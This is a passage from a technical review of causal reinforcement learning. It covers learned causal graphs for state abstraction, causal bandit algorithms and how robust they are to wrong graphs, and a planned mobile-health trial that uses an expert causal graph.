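CDL draws the arrow if this number exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.02. Suppose a switch is on half the time, and a lamp's next state matches the switch 90% of the time. If nothing else helps predict the lamp, the switch scores about 0.37 and a clock on the wall scores 0.

CDL removes many spurious links by testing whether a variable improves a prediction that already uses all the others. Two boxes on a conveyor belt move together, so the position of one helps predict the position of the other. But if the agent already knows the belt's speed and the second box's current position, knowing where the first box is doesn't improve the prediction, so CDL draws no arrow between them.

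CDL trains one network per variable, because training one for every pair of variables would take a lot of computation. Each network turns each input into a list of numbers, takes the largest number in each position across the lists, and predicts from the result. Setting an input's numbers to minus infinity removes that input, because it can then never supply the largest number. This lets the same network make predictions with any input missing.

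### Dropping what the agent cannot influence or use

Once it has a graph, CDL sorts the state variables into three groups:

- controllable variables, which the action affects directly or indirectly, such as a door that a robot can open
- action-relevant variables, which the action cannot change but which affect controllable ones, such as an obstacle that may block the door
- action-irrelevant variables, such as the clock.

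The agent's state contains the first two groups of variables. CDL chooses them without using the reward, so the same state works for many tasks. This state fails when the reward depends on a variable from the last group, for example if the robot earned a reward only for opening the door at 1 pm. Wang and colleagues assume such tasks are relatively uncommon.

CDL was tested in two main simulators. In the chemical one, an action changes the colour of one of ten objects, and the change spreads to other objects along a hidden graph. CDL classified 99.1% to 100% of possible arrows correctly, depending on the graph. The other simulator has a robot arm, a movable block, a fixed block, a block that moves at random and three markers that nothing can touch. There CDL's accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for an earlier method that learns masks with a penalty on arrows.

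The accuracy of 90.2% overstates how well CDL recovered the graph, because most of the 552 possible arrows do not exist and a graph with no arrows would have scored about 75%. Of the arrows that CDL drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. These figures imply that CDL missed about 52 of roughly 135 real arrows. Many of the missed arrows came from the fixed block and the randomly moving one, which seldom touched the arm. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best match with the true graph, which is impossible when the true graph is unknown.

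Even this incomplete graph was useful. When the experimenters gave irrelevant variables values that had not occurred in training, the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60–90% in some of the complex environments, while CDL's hardly changed. CDL also learned to lift and stack blocks with less data than the other methods, although its advantage was smaller on easier tasks. In another simulator, where five objects could push or block one another, every variable affected every other. The correct graph contained every possible arrow, so learning it gave no benefit.

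### A smaller state for each task

CDL keeps every variable the agent can control, so a robot that has to stack one of three movable blocks tracks all three. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a self-driving car using CDL would ignore traffic lights because it cannot change them.

Their method, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), applies the same kind of test to the reward. It keeps only the reward's causal ancestors, the set that Zhang and colleagues proved to be a bisimulation. The traffic light now stays in the state, and the two unused blocks drop out. The arrows between state variables do not depend on the task, so CBM can learn them once. For a new task in the same environment, it only has to learn which variables affect the new reward.

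CBM learns the reward's causes while it trains the policy, so the set of relevant variables can change. When it does, CBM resets the policy and retrains it on stored data.

CBM also predicts the next state differently. An arm moves an object only when they touch, so a tiny change in position can make a large difference. Networks that output a single prediction tend to smooth over such jumps. CBM's network instead scores thousands of candidate values and picks the best one. For 25,000 transitions this took 163 seconds, compared with 6 for an ordinary network, but it reduced the error from 0.09 to 0.05. The next table compares the two kinds of network when both receive the reward's true causes:

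| Share classified correctly | Single prediction | Scored candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Arrows, tool environment | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables to keep or drop, picking up a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Variables to keep or drop, stacking | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Variables to keep or drop, using a tool | 80.0% | 98.8% |

A difference of three percentage points in the arrows leads to a difference of up to 42 points in the variables. One likely reason is that a single false arrow from an irrelevant variable to a relevant one makes the irrelevant variable look relevant. With ten relevant variables and a 5% chance of a false arrow in each test, an irrelevant variable has a 40% chance of staying in the state.

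In the full comparison, every method used scored candidates, so CBM and CDL differed only in the variables they kept. CBM learned at least as fast as CDL and two other abstraction methods on all five tasks. On three of them, it came close to an agent that received the correct state from the start. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up an L-shaped tool, pull a distant block closer with it and put the block in a pot. After 40,000 episodes, an agent with the full state had learned only to grasp the tool, while CBM learned much faster.

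Wang and colleagues added 40 distractor variables to every environment, 20 of pure noise and 20 that were random mixtures of the action. This favours methods that drop variables, and may help explain why a small state was so useful here but made little difference in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

### When the state is hidden

A robot with a camera receives images rather than a list of variables. In *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden variables produce the images, the rewards and their own next values. As in GRD, masks of ones and zeros record the arrows of the causal graph. The action-sufficient state consists of the hidden variables that are causal ancestors of the reward.

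A neural network learns the hidden variables from sequences of images, actions and rewards. Its training objective favours accurate predictions and penalises arrows in the graph. It also favours retained variables that carry information about future rewards and discarded variables that carry none.

Huang and colleagues prove that the action-sufficient state is a minimal set for learning a policy, assuming the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. "Minimal" is slightly too strong, because the set can include variables that help the agent predict rewards but don't affect which action is best. For example, if sunshine adds 1 to the reward whatever the agent does, sunshine belongs to the set.

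The harder question is whether data can reveal the hidden variables at all. Huang and colleagues answer it only for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Their proof requires that

- the observations and rewards together have at least as many dimensions as the hidden state
- the matrices that link the hidden state to the observations and rewards, and to its own next value, lose no information
- the actions are independent random draws, and the state's distribution does not change over time
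- the noise in the hidden state has variance 1.

Even then, the data determine the hidden variables only up to an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. This matters for dropping variables. Suppose the reward depends on a hidden variable $x$ but not on another one, $y$. A model with the rotated variables

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}$$

can fit the data equally well, but now the reward depends on both, because $x = (u+v)/\sqrt 2$. An agent that used $u$ and $v$ could drop neither. The penalty on arrows favours $x$ and $y$, since they need fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that training finds them. Huang and colleagues leave the nonlinear case, which includes most real images, for future work.

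The method worked well on images from CarRacing, a driving game, where it kept 21 of 32 hidden dimensions. With natural videos in the background, its average score after 2,000 episodes was 938, compared with 803 for DBC and 621 for Dreamer, an agent that learns from predicted future states. A version that also trained on simulated experience scored 954. The lead over DBC is smaller than the statistical uncertainty (the standard errors are 87 and 113). The comparison also limited every method to 21 dimensions, the number that Huang and colleagues' method had kept.

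### Exploring to improve the graph

An agent can find more arrows if it chooses its actions with that aim. While CDL collects data, it rewards the agent for reaching situations that a model with all the variables predicts better than the causal model does, which suggests that an arrow is missing. This reward raised the share of possible arrows identified correctly only slightly, from 89.1% when the agent selected its movements at random to 90.2%.

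*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng et al., 2025) extends this approach with a method called ECL. Empowerment measures an agent's control as the most information its choice of action can give about the next state. It is $\log 4$ if four actions lead to four different rooms, and 0 if they all lead to the same room. ECL alternates between exploring the environment and updating its causal graph. The exploration policy is meant to seek situations where empowerment is higher under the causal model than under the model with all the variables. To simplify the computation, it instead seeks actions on which the two models' predictions differ most, so its exploration is similar to CDL's.

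On the most complicated chemical graph, ECL found 97% of the real arrows, compared with 92% for CDL, but it also added slightly more false arrows than CDL did. It earned more reward than CDL on robot-arm tasks. While the agent learns a task, ECL gives it a bonus for reaching situations that the causal model predicts less accurately than the full model does, which makes the agent less dependent on an incomplete graph.

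Recommender systems have too many variables for a different reason, because their state combines a user's history, the properties of items and the context. Wang, Chen and Yao (2025), in *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation*, present PGCR, which edits states instead of testing arrows. One policy learns to produce an altered version of a user's state. An expert policy, trained beforehand, then makes the same recommendation in both versions. The editing policy earns

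$$\exp(-\lambda W),$$

where $W$ is the distance between the two distributions of user feedback. An encoder then learns to give both versions the same representation, so that it ignores whatever the edit changed.

PGCR raised the average total reward in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three RL algorithms. On the video dataset KuaiRec, the reward rose from 9.2 to 14.2 with one algorithm. Replacing the edited states with random ones gave only 10.4, so the learned edits contribute to the gain. But neither the editing policy's objective nor the encoder's requires PGCR to find the relevant variables. An edit that changes nothing earns the editing policy the highest possible reward, and an encoder that gives every state the same representation has no error. PGCR also needs an environment that can respond to the altered states while the editing policy is learning, which a fixed dataset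 cannot do.

### How a rare effect can remove a needed variable

Suppose a robot arm has to pass a fixed post, which stands on the left or the right with equal probability. In 1% of time steps, the arm is so close that the post's position decides whether it can move. In those steps, the position provides $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information about the arm's movement. It provides none in the other steps, so the average is about 0.007. A test with a threshold of 0.02 therefore misses the arrow from the post to the arm, and the agent drops the post from its state. It then has to guess which side is free, and succeeds half the time instead of always.

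More data of the same kind would not help, because the true average is 0.007. If the robot instead spent 5% of its time next to the post, the average would be 0.035 and the test would detect the arrow. The learned graph therefore depends on how the agent behaved while collecting data.

Missing one arrow can also make the agent discard more than one variable. If a motor moves the post and the agent misses the arrow from the post to the arm, it discards both the post and the motor, because neither has a path to the reward. But CDL counts a variable as controllable if the graph has any path to it from the action, so it could miss many arrows in the manipulation environment and still find all the controllable variables.

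A lower threshold would keep the post but also more irrelevant variables. Keeping an irrelevant variable is usually less harmful than dropping a relevant one, but the score used to choose CDL's threshold gives false and missed arrows equal weight.

Another remedy is to let the graph depend on the situation. An agent that tested only the steps in which the arm was near the post would get the full 0.69. Causal influence detection uses the same idea to tell when a robot can affect an object. Wang and colleagues note that such local arrows can make the graph much sparser, because an object depends on the robot's hand only while the hand is touching it. They also note that the method has to work out from the current state which arrows apply, and may choose wrongly in an unfamiliar state. One method with local arrows, Neural Production Systems, predicted 88% of colours correctly in a chemical environment,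 but only 36% when the objects were in unfamiliar positions. CDL scored 97% in both cases. This is a harsh test of local arrows in general, because Neural Production Systems allows each object only one cause at a time and some objects in the test had several. Cao and colleagues plan to extend ECL to discover local arrows.

### What the agent takes for granted

CDL's guarantee requires several assumptions. *On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2024) makes similar assumptions for a method that keeps the variables a recommendation directly changes, together with their ancestors.

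Faithfulness is necessary because the agent deletes an arrow whenever it finds no dependence. It wrongly deletes arrows if two variables contain the same information. Suppose the state includes a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each reading adds nothing once the other is known, so both score 0 and the agent drops the temperature altogether. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases and give the example of a robot whose state includes both its joint angles and the position of its hand.

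The methods also assume that variables do not affect one another within a time step. CDL's chemical simulator violates this assumption, because a colour change spreads through several objects in one step. CDL still found the arrows from one step to the next, but a model that predicts each colour separately cannot reproduce how the new colours depend on one another.

Hidden common causes can produce false arrows in the learned graph. In a recommender system, an approaching holiday may affect both what people browse today and what they buy tomorrow, so the agent may draw a false arrow from browsing to purchases. An agent can detect some of these cases. CDL assumes that every variable depends on its own previous value, so today's browsing is a collider between yesterday's browsing and the holiday. Yesterday's browsing therefore helps predict tomorrow's purchases even given today's state, which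 would be impossible if the state were Markov.

An agent has to explore broadly enough to observe every effect that matters. An agent that never opens a drawer has no evidence that its actions affect the contents.

CDL and CBM require a state that is already divided into meaningful variables. Pixels are poor variables because the same pixel may show the road in one frame and a tree in the next. The hidden-state method of Huang and colleagues and the image version of ECL learn their own variables, and both did well with distracting videos in the background, so a designer does not always have to list the variables by hand. But the existing proof does not cover a game like CarRacing, and a high score does not show that each learned dimension corresponds to a separate cause. A designer with access to the simulator could test for this correspondence by changing only the car's speed and checking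 whether most of the 21 dimensions stay the same.

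## Where does the graph come from, and what if it is wrong?

A designer can ask experts for the graph, run a causal discovery algorithm on data, or start from an incomplete graph and let the agent update its beliefs about the rest. Experts make mistakes, and an agent that learns its own graph, as CDL does, can miss an arrow that any domain expert would have drawn.

### Asking experts and searching data

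Experts find it easier to name arrows than to rule them out. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that physicians can readily link diabetes to glucose level, although much of what affects a patient remains unknown. But a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, so the designer has to ask about those as well. For each ordered pair of variables, the designer can ask, "If we changed A and held everything else fixed, could B change?" Ten variables give 90 such questions, plus 45 about whether a pair has an unrecorded common cause. Timing answers many of the 90, because a later variable cannot affect an earlier one. If experts disagree about an arrow, it is usually safer to keep it, because an unnecessary arrow mainly increases the amount of data needed.

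Many causal discovery algorithms instead test which variables are independent given which others, and keep the graphs that fit the results. These algorithms typically assume faithfulness, and many also assume causal sufficiency. Mutti and colleagues warn that learning a full graph this way can take an impractical amount of data, and that some arrows may not carry over from one patient to the next.

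### Three graphs that fit the same data

Even unlimited data may leave several graphs standing. Suppose an app records whether a user slept well, is in a good mood and is active. Each is true on half of all days. Sleep matches mood on 80% of days, activity matches mood on 80% of days, and the two are independent given mood. Three graphs can produce exactly these data, and statisticians call them Markov equivalent. They differ in what happens if the app puts the user in a good mood, say with a funny video that has no other effect:

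| Graph | Slept well under do(good mood) | Active under do(good mood) |
|---|---|---|
| sleep → mood → activity | 50% | 80% |
| activity → mood → sleep | 80% | 50% |
| sleep ← mood → activity | 80% | 80% |

In the passive records both figures are 80% on good-mood days, whichever graph is right. One experiment on mood separates all three. (Here "sleep" would have to mean the following night's sleep for the second and third graphs to make sense, which shows how much a time stamp can settle.)

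A fourth graph, sleep → mood ← activity, is not in the group. It implies that sleep and activity are independent, but in the data they match on 68% of days. In general, two graphs without hidden variables are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not connected to each other.

### Which claims can data test?

If every common cause is recorded, every missing arrow implies some independence that data can contradict. If some common causes are hidden, there may be no such independence to test. In the walking app, an analyst who has recorded stress can test the missing arrow from prompt to motivation. An analyst without the stress data can't, because prompt and motivation are dependent both overall and among walkers.

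Passing a test is weak evidence when data are scarce, because the test can easily miss a small direct effect. Failing one is not conclusive either, because an analyst who tests 45 independences at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms.

The hardest claim to check is that there are no hidden common causes. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives a proof for the case where a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$, but neither affects the other. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ would explain the resulting correlation equally well, so passive data cannot rule that arrow out. An experiment can, because setting $X$ leaves $Y$ unchanged. Comparing the experiment with the passive records also reveals the confounding. If the two agreed, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the effects of two hidden causes could cancel.

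### Testing the Markov property

RL data are time series, but ordinary independence tests assume that observations are independent of one another. If the temperature and a user's mood are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, a standard correlation test at the 5% level will report a relation between them about half the time. Each series drifts slowly, so 950 days of data contain only about as much information on their correlation as 100 independent pairs. A longer series does not lower the rate of false alarms, because the test overstates its precision by the same factor at any length.

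A test of the Markov property avoids this problem by working with prediction errors. If the state is Markov, nothing earlier should help to predict the next one, so the analyst computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big(S_{t+1} - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t]\big)\big(S_{t-1} - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[S_{t-1} \mid S_t, A_t]\big)$$

and checks whether it is close to zero. The first bracket is the error in predicting the next state, and the second is the part of the previous state that the current one does not account for. The analyst repeats this with transformed states, such as their squares, because the past might affect the spread of the next state and not its average. The two predictions need flexible models. If the true relation is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the previous state can help predict the leftover curve, and a perfectly good Markov state will fail.

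The test result can also depend on whether the data are pooled across users. In the earlier example, each user's daily activity is a fixed personal level plus noise. Within one user's records the level never changes, so the days look independent and the test passes. Across users, activity two days ago still helps to predict today's activity once yesterday's is known, with a partial correlation of 1/3. Three consecutive days from each of about 70 users would give an 80% chance of detecting this. A designer should therefore test the data in the form the agent will learn from, whether pooled or separated by user.

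A state that passes may still mislead, as the manager's records did in the inventory example.

### Hedging against a failed separator

An agent can keep checking the graph while it acts, instead of testing it beforehand. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022) study this in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*. After each action, the agent sees some variables $Z$ as well as the reward. If $Z$ d-separates action from reward, the agent can use C-UCB, Lu and colleagues' algorithm for sharing data between actions. With $|A|$ actions and $|Z|$ possible values of $Z$, regret is then of order $\sqrt{|Z|T}$ instead of $\sqrt{|A|T}$. In the earlier example with 100 wordings of a prompt, this reduces regret sevenfold.

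If the separator fails, C-UCB can settle on a bad action for good. Bilodeau and colleagues construct environments where it loses at least 1/120 of a point per round in the long run, even though it knows exactly how each action affects $Z$. Their own algorithm, HAC-UCB, adds a safeguard:

1. It tries every action equally often for about $5\sqrt{T}$ rounds in all, and replaces the supplied probabilities of $Z$ if they look wrong.
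2. It then follows C-UCB. In every round it compares two estimates of each action's reward, one from that action's own results and one calculated through $Z$.
3. If they ever disagree by more than chance would explain, it switches permanently to ordinary UCB.

HAC-UCB keeps the $\sqrt{|Z|T}$ rate when the separator holds, and when it doesn't, regret grows at most like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. The second guarantee is weak in practice because its constants are large. With 100 actions and two values of $Z$, the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret until about $10^{15}$ rounds. In simulations, HAC-UCB matched C-UCB when the separator held. When the separator failed, HAC-UCB did worse than UCB but far better than C-UCB.

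Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have the best rate in both cases. A rough version of the argument goes as follows. Let $R_1$ be the agent's regret when the separator holds and every action but one is worse by $\Delta$. The agent has then tried a typical bad action only about $R_1/(\Delta|A|)$ times. Now give one of those actions a direct effect that makes it the best by $\Delta$. Noticing this takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries, and an agent that does not notice loses about $\Delta T$. If $R_2$ is the most it may lose when the separator fails, then, ignoring constants,

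$$R_1 \times R_2 \ge |A|\,T.$$

An agent with the best possible $R_2$, $\sqrt{|A|T}$, therefore gains nothing from the separator. *Causal Bandits: The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) proves this general tradeoff and shows that an agent can reach any reasonable point on it, up to logarithmic factors. The method alternates between a causal and an ordinary algorithm and never drops either one permanently. In the example with 100 wordings, an agent that wants the full sevenfold gain has to accept a guarantee seven times worse than UCB's if the separator fails.

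They also show that, in the worst case, the separator does not help an agent that starts with no information about how each action affects $Z$. For the separator to help over 10,000 rounds, the agent must start with estimates of the probabilities of $Z$ under each action that are accurate to within about one percentage point.

### Acting without a graph

If no graph is available, an agent could learn one first and then use it. *Causal Bandits without prior knowledge using separating sets* (2020) works with any discovery algorithm that can find a separating set, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that its estimates were biased in experiments and that it has no convergence guarantee. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (2021) assumes causal sufficiency, faithfulness and a minimum strength for every effect. Without that minimum, no finite number of experiments can determine whether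 an arrow exists.

Other methods learn only part of the graph. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023) looks only for the reward's parents. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that knowing part of the graph is enough for regret per round to shrink towards zero, even with hidden common causes.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025) argue in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that even finding the reward's parents can be wasteful. In their example, all variables are 0 by default. The reward is 1 only if the agent sets all of the reward's parents to 1, which also makes every other variable 1. The best action therefore doesn't show which variables are the parents, and any action that would help identify them gives a reward of 0.

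Their alternative is to pick a random sample of actions and run UCB on it. Suppose the agent can set all of ten yes-or-no variables, and three of them are parents of the reward. One in eight of the 1,024 combinations gives the parents their best values, so a sample of 30 contains a best action 98% of the time. The regret has the same order as with a known graph, up to logarithmic factors. The method assumes causal sufficiency and requires knowing the number of parents. Not knowing the graph increases regret more when the agent can set only some of the variables at once. If it can set only three at a time, the worst-case regret rises from order $\sqrt{8T}$ with a known graph to at least order $\sqrt{120T}$ without one.

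Despite this result, graphs can still be useful to someone with old data. *Causal Bandit over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) combines passive records with experiments in an algorithm called BA-UCB. For each possible intervention, the algorithm compares passive and experimental estimates to find an adjustment set, a group of variables that removes confounding when controlled for. In the human coach example, the passive estimate of a prompt's effect was 1.1 without adjustment and 0.5 after adjusting for rest. If a short experiment gives 0.6, and chance could explain a difference of up to 0.2, the algorithm keeps rest as an adjustment set and rejects the empty set (no adjustment). It then averages the passive and experimental estimates, weighted by the amount of data, and tries the intervention with the highest upper confidence bound.

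With enough passive data, the main term of the regret bound no longer depends on the number of interventions. With 49 interventions, that term is about seven times smaller than UCB's. Zhao and Zhou assume linear effects, Gaussian noise and a minimum gap between right and wrong adjusted estimates, but not faithfulness. If hidden common causes leave an intervention without a valid adjustment set, the algorithm is designed to use experiments for that intervention instead.

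Their simulations also show that considering only the reward's parents can miss the best intervention. The agent could set one variable at a time to a fixed level, and in 22 of 100 random ten-variable graphs the best variable to set was not a parent of the reward. For example, if $X_2 = 2X_1$ and the reward equals $X_2$, setting $X_1$ to 1 gives a reward twice as large as setting $X_2$ to 1. A competing method restricted to likely parents did badly in such cases, but it beat BA-UCB in larger graphs where the best variable to set was a parent.

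Not knowing the variables costs more still. Yan, Acartürk and Tajer (2025), in *Reward-Oriented Causal Representation Learning*, consider an agent that must extract hidden causal variables from high-dimensional observations, and have it learn them only as precisely as the reward requires. With $n$ hidden variables, $d$ observed dimensions and total uncertainty $u$ about the graph, regret is of order

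$$d^{1/3} n^{1/3} u^{2/3}\, T^{2/3} + u\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. A lower bound has the same form, with the number of causal paths in place of $u$, so a better algorithm could not avoid the $T^{2/3}$. The results cover linear causal models.

### Starting from part of a graph

Mutti and colleagues let a designer supply the arrows that experts are sure of and leave the others open. Their algorithm, C-PSRL, considers every graph that contains those arrows and gives no variable more than a fixed number of causes. It maintains a probability distribution over these graphs and, for each graph, a distribution over the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it samples a graph and then a model under that graph, computes the best policy for that model, and follows it. After the episode, it updates the distributions.

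With $d$ state and action variables, and at least $\eta$ known causes for each next-state variable, the part of the regret bound due to the unknown graph is proportional to

$$\sqrt{2^{\,d-\eta}\,K}$$

over $K$ episodes. Two known causes per variable halve it. In random environments with nine state and action variables, C-PSRL knew two causes of each variable and did almost as well as an agent with the complete graph. In a taxi simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, it found a good policy within 400 episodes, while the same method without a graph was still losing reward at a constant rate.

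C-PSRL can recover an arrow the expert forgot because it treats only the listed arrows as certain, whereas an agent that treats the expert's whole graph as certain cannot. But a false arrow on the list can permanently exclude a true cause. If each variable is limited to three causes and one has three true causes, a false listed arrow forces every candidate graph to omit one of them, however much data the agent collects. Mutti and colleagues leave wrong priors to future work, and their model excludes hidden common causes.

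A softer prior would give each possible arrow a probability. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that prompts do not affect motivation directly, and the data are ten times as likely if there is a direct effect as if there is none. The probability of a direct effect then rises from 10% to 53%. If the expert had been 100% sure, that probability would have stayed at zero.

### Changing one arrow at a time

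A designer who has to commit to a graph can at least find out which of its assumptions matter by changing one arrow, deriving the design again, and checking whether the reward, actions or state change. This needs no data. For example, suppose a version of the walking app records stress before each prompt and treats every day separately. It can also change its background colour, which the graph connects to nothing.

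| Change to the graph | Reward | Actions | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Motivation predicted from walk and stress | Prompt | Today's stress |
| Add prompt → motivation | Prediction no longer safe | Same | Same |
| Add a hidden cause of walk and motivation | Prediction no longer safe | Same | Same |
| Add colour → walk | Same | Prompt and colour | Same |
| Add yesterday's walk → today's walk | Same | Same | Add yesterday's walk |
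| Reverse walk → motivation | No useful mediator | None worth taking | None needed |

The designer can then spend time and money on the claims that change the design. The designer learns little from sensitivity tests that leave the design unchanged, which was the weakness of the misspecification tests on HeartSteps.

If a claim matters, the next step is to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example of annoying prompts, the direct effect reverses the decision only if its harm exceeds the 0.2 gained through walking. An expert may not be able to rule out annoyance entirely, but may be confident that its effect is smaller than that.

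A weak arrow early in a long chain is worth checking carefully, because later steps can amplify its effect. In *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) prove a lower bound on regret using two systems that differ in a single arrow but have very different expected rewards, because the difference builds up through the later layers. If an effect of 0.1 doubled at each of four later steps, it would become 1.6.

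Changing arrows one at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination. If the app's graph includes annoyance as an unconnected variable, adding either prompt → annoyance or annoyance → motivation alone changes nothing. Adding both creates a second path from prompt to motivation, and the predicted reward is no longer safe. A computer can check every pair of possible arrows among ten variables, since there are only about 4,000.

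## How did one graph perform as the basis of a whole health-trial algorithm?

A wrong arrow in a causal graph can do more damage when a designer bases several decisions on that graph. Liu and colleagues take this risk in ADAPT, their planned trial of activity suggestions, where a single expert graph shapes the algorithm's state, its estimates of hidden variables, its treatment of benefit and harm, and its rewards.

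The plan is to enrol 150 patients in cardiac rehabilitation, about 75 of whom will use the algorithm for 36 weeks. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion through the HeartSteps app. The aim is to make people feel better about being active, in the hope that they will keep it up. A survey every Sunday evening measures this with 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the outcome is the average answer. After the first week, a coin toss decides whether people get all 12 questions or only three, and some people will not respond at all. The algorithm therefore makes up to 432 decisions for each participant but receives at most 36 weekly outcomes, only about half of them complete.

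### One prompt, two pathways

If the app sends a prompt on a Tuesday morning, the user may walk more during the next four hours. They may also give a more positive answer when the app asks on Wednesday morning how they expect their next activity to feel. In the graph, both changes raise the score in that Sunday's survey, and a higher score tends to carry over to later weeks.

The same prompt can also annoy the user, who may then open the app less, leave the activity tracker off or skip Wednesday's check-in. In the graph, these changes lower perceived utility (how useful the user finds the app), which reduces walking and anticipated enjoyment the following week. The harm therefore affects the outcome on the second Sunday, 12 days after the prompt, and an algorithm that used only the first Sunday's outcome would miss it.

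A single prompt has very little effect on either Sunday. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it raises Wednesday's answer by 0.1 points. Wednesday's is one of six answers that week, so the weekly average rises by about 0.017. If 30% of this carries over to the outcome, Sunday's score rises by 0.005. A user who changes one of the 12 survey answers by one point moves the score by 0.083, about 17 times as much.

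### Estimating what the surveys miss

The algorithm's state consists of 15 numbers. Three describe the weekly variables: an estimate of the outcome, the uncertainty of that estimate, and an estimate of perceived utility. Five summarise the mediators so far that week, giving more weight to recent ones. The other seven describe the context, such as recent steps, recent prompts and the time of day. As with the HeartSteps state, the designers used the graph to decide which parts of the past can still affect the future.

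If a user completes the full survey, the algorithm has that week's outcome. Otherwise, like the HeartSteps survey algorithm, it weights possible histories of the outcome by how well they fit the short survey, the step counts and the morning answers. This assumes that, among people with the same perceived utility and recorded history, those who skip the survey feel the same about exercise as those who complete it. If people tend to skip the survey in weeks when exercise feels awful, the estimates will be too high.

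Liu and colleagues estimate perceived utility with a simpler formula, which they fitted to data from an earlier trial and will keep fixed during the new one. Completing every daily check-in instead of none raises the estimate by about 0.9, so skipping one of six lowers it by about 0.15. Wearing the tracker every day instead of never raises it by about 0.2. People also rate the app in the weekly survey, but the formula gives these ratings zero weight. The algorithm therefore estimates how useful people find the app entirely from their behaviour, and it can't easily distinguish a user who leaves the tracker at home during a holiday from one who is tired of the prompts.

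### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm learns by randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which uses a linear Q-function with 27 coefficients to predict the value of prompting and of not prompting. The graph guided the choice of state variables, but Liu and colleagues decided on scientific grounds, and to keep the model small, which of those variables could change the effect of a prompt.

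RLSVI keeps many copies of the Q-function, each with a different plausible set of coefficients. If sending a prompt has the higher estimated value in 70% of the copies, the app sends one with probability 0.7. Each action keeps its minimum probability of 0.1. Researchers will therefore know the probability of every action, which Gao and colleagues could not yet calculate for their HeartSteps algorithm. Coin tosses determine the first week's prompts. From the second week, the algorithm refits all the copies every Monday night, separately for each participant.

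As in HeartSteps, the refit compares each decision's predicted value with a target based on the best predicted value at the next decision. Only the last target of the cycle includes the reward. The cycle here is a week, so only one target in twelve contains the outcome directly, and the rest depend on earlier estimates.

Data from the earlier trial supply a prior, or starting distribution, for the coefficients. A regression on everyone's data gives the averages, and differences between people determine how far a new participant's coefficients may depart from those averages. In the tests, however, Liu and colleagues multiplied the Q-function's variances by ten and reset its averages to zero, so the learner began with no preference for or against prompting.

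They compared this standard version with several alternatives:

- a lower discount factor, 0.5 instead of 0.9, which gives an outcome three weeks later 13% of its full weight instead of 73%
- a separate value function for the start of each week, based only on the three weekly numbers
- potential-based shaping with perceived utility as the potential, so that a user who comes to find the app more useful produces a bonus straight away
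- the same shaping combined with reward redistribution, which divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions.

Redistribution first uses a set of regressions to estimate how much the morning and afternoon prompts each contributed to mediators such as the next day's check-in. Another regression then uses these contributions to predict 12 instalments that should add up to the weekly reward. A prompt can affect its instalment only through the mediators, so this step depends on surrogacy. If prompts directly made exercise feel like a chore, the instalments would not include that harm.

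### Simulated patients

The earlier trial lasted 12 weeks, and each suggestion was randomized by coin toss. The planned enrolment was 60 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial (ADAPT MRT)*. By late July 2026, 43 had finished. Liu and colleagues excluded the eight with too little data and the seven whose scores were already close to the maximum, then built a simulated patient from each of the remaining 28.

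Some of these patients provided little data. Ten completed all 11 weekly check-ins in the analysis, but two completed only one. The models for steps and feelings about exercise therefore supplement each patient's data with data from the whole group.

Each simulated trial drew 75 patients from the 28, with repeats, and followed them for 36 weeks. The researchers ran 200 trials for each of three effect sizes. To measure effect size, they trained a strong policy for each simulated patient, compared its total outcome with that of never prompting, and divided the gain by how much the total varies by chance without prompts. The effect size was 0.48 in the original simulator, 0.28 in a version with stronger burden, and 0.81 in one with stronger benefits. The strong policy had access to every weekly outcome and did not have to keep its probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the real algorithm should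 achieve less.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, discount 0.9 | Indistinguishable from random prompting at all three effect sizes |
| Standard, discount 0.5 | Worse than with 0.9 |
| Separate weekly value function | No better than the standard version, and slightly worse when the effect was weak |
| Shaping | Indistinguishable from random prompting at all three effect sizes |
| Shaping and redistribution | Better than random prompting, slightly at the two smaller effect sizes and clearly at the largest |

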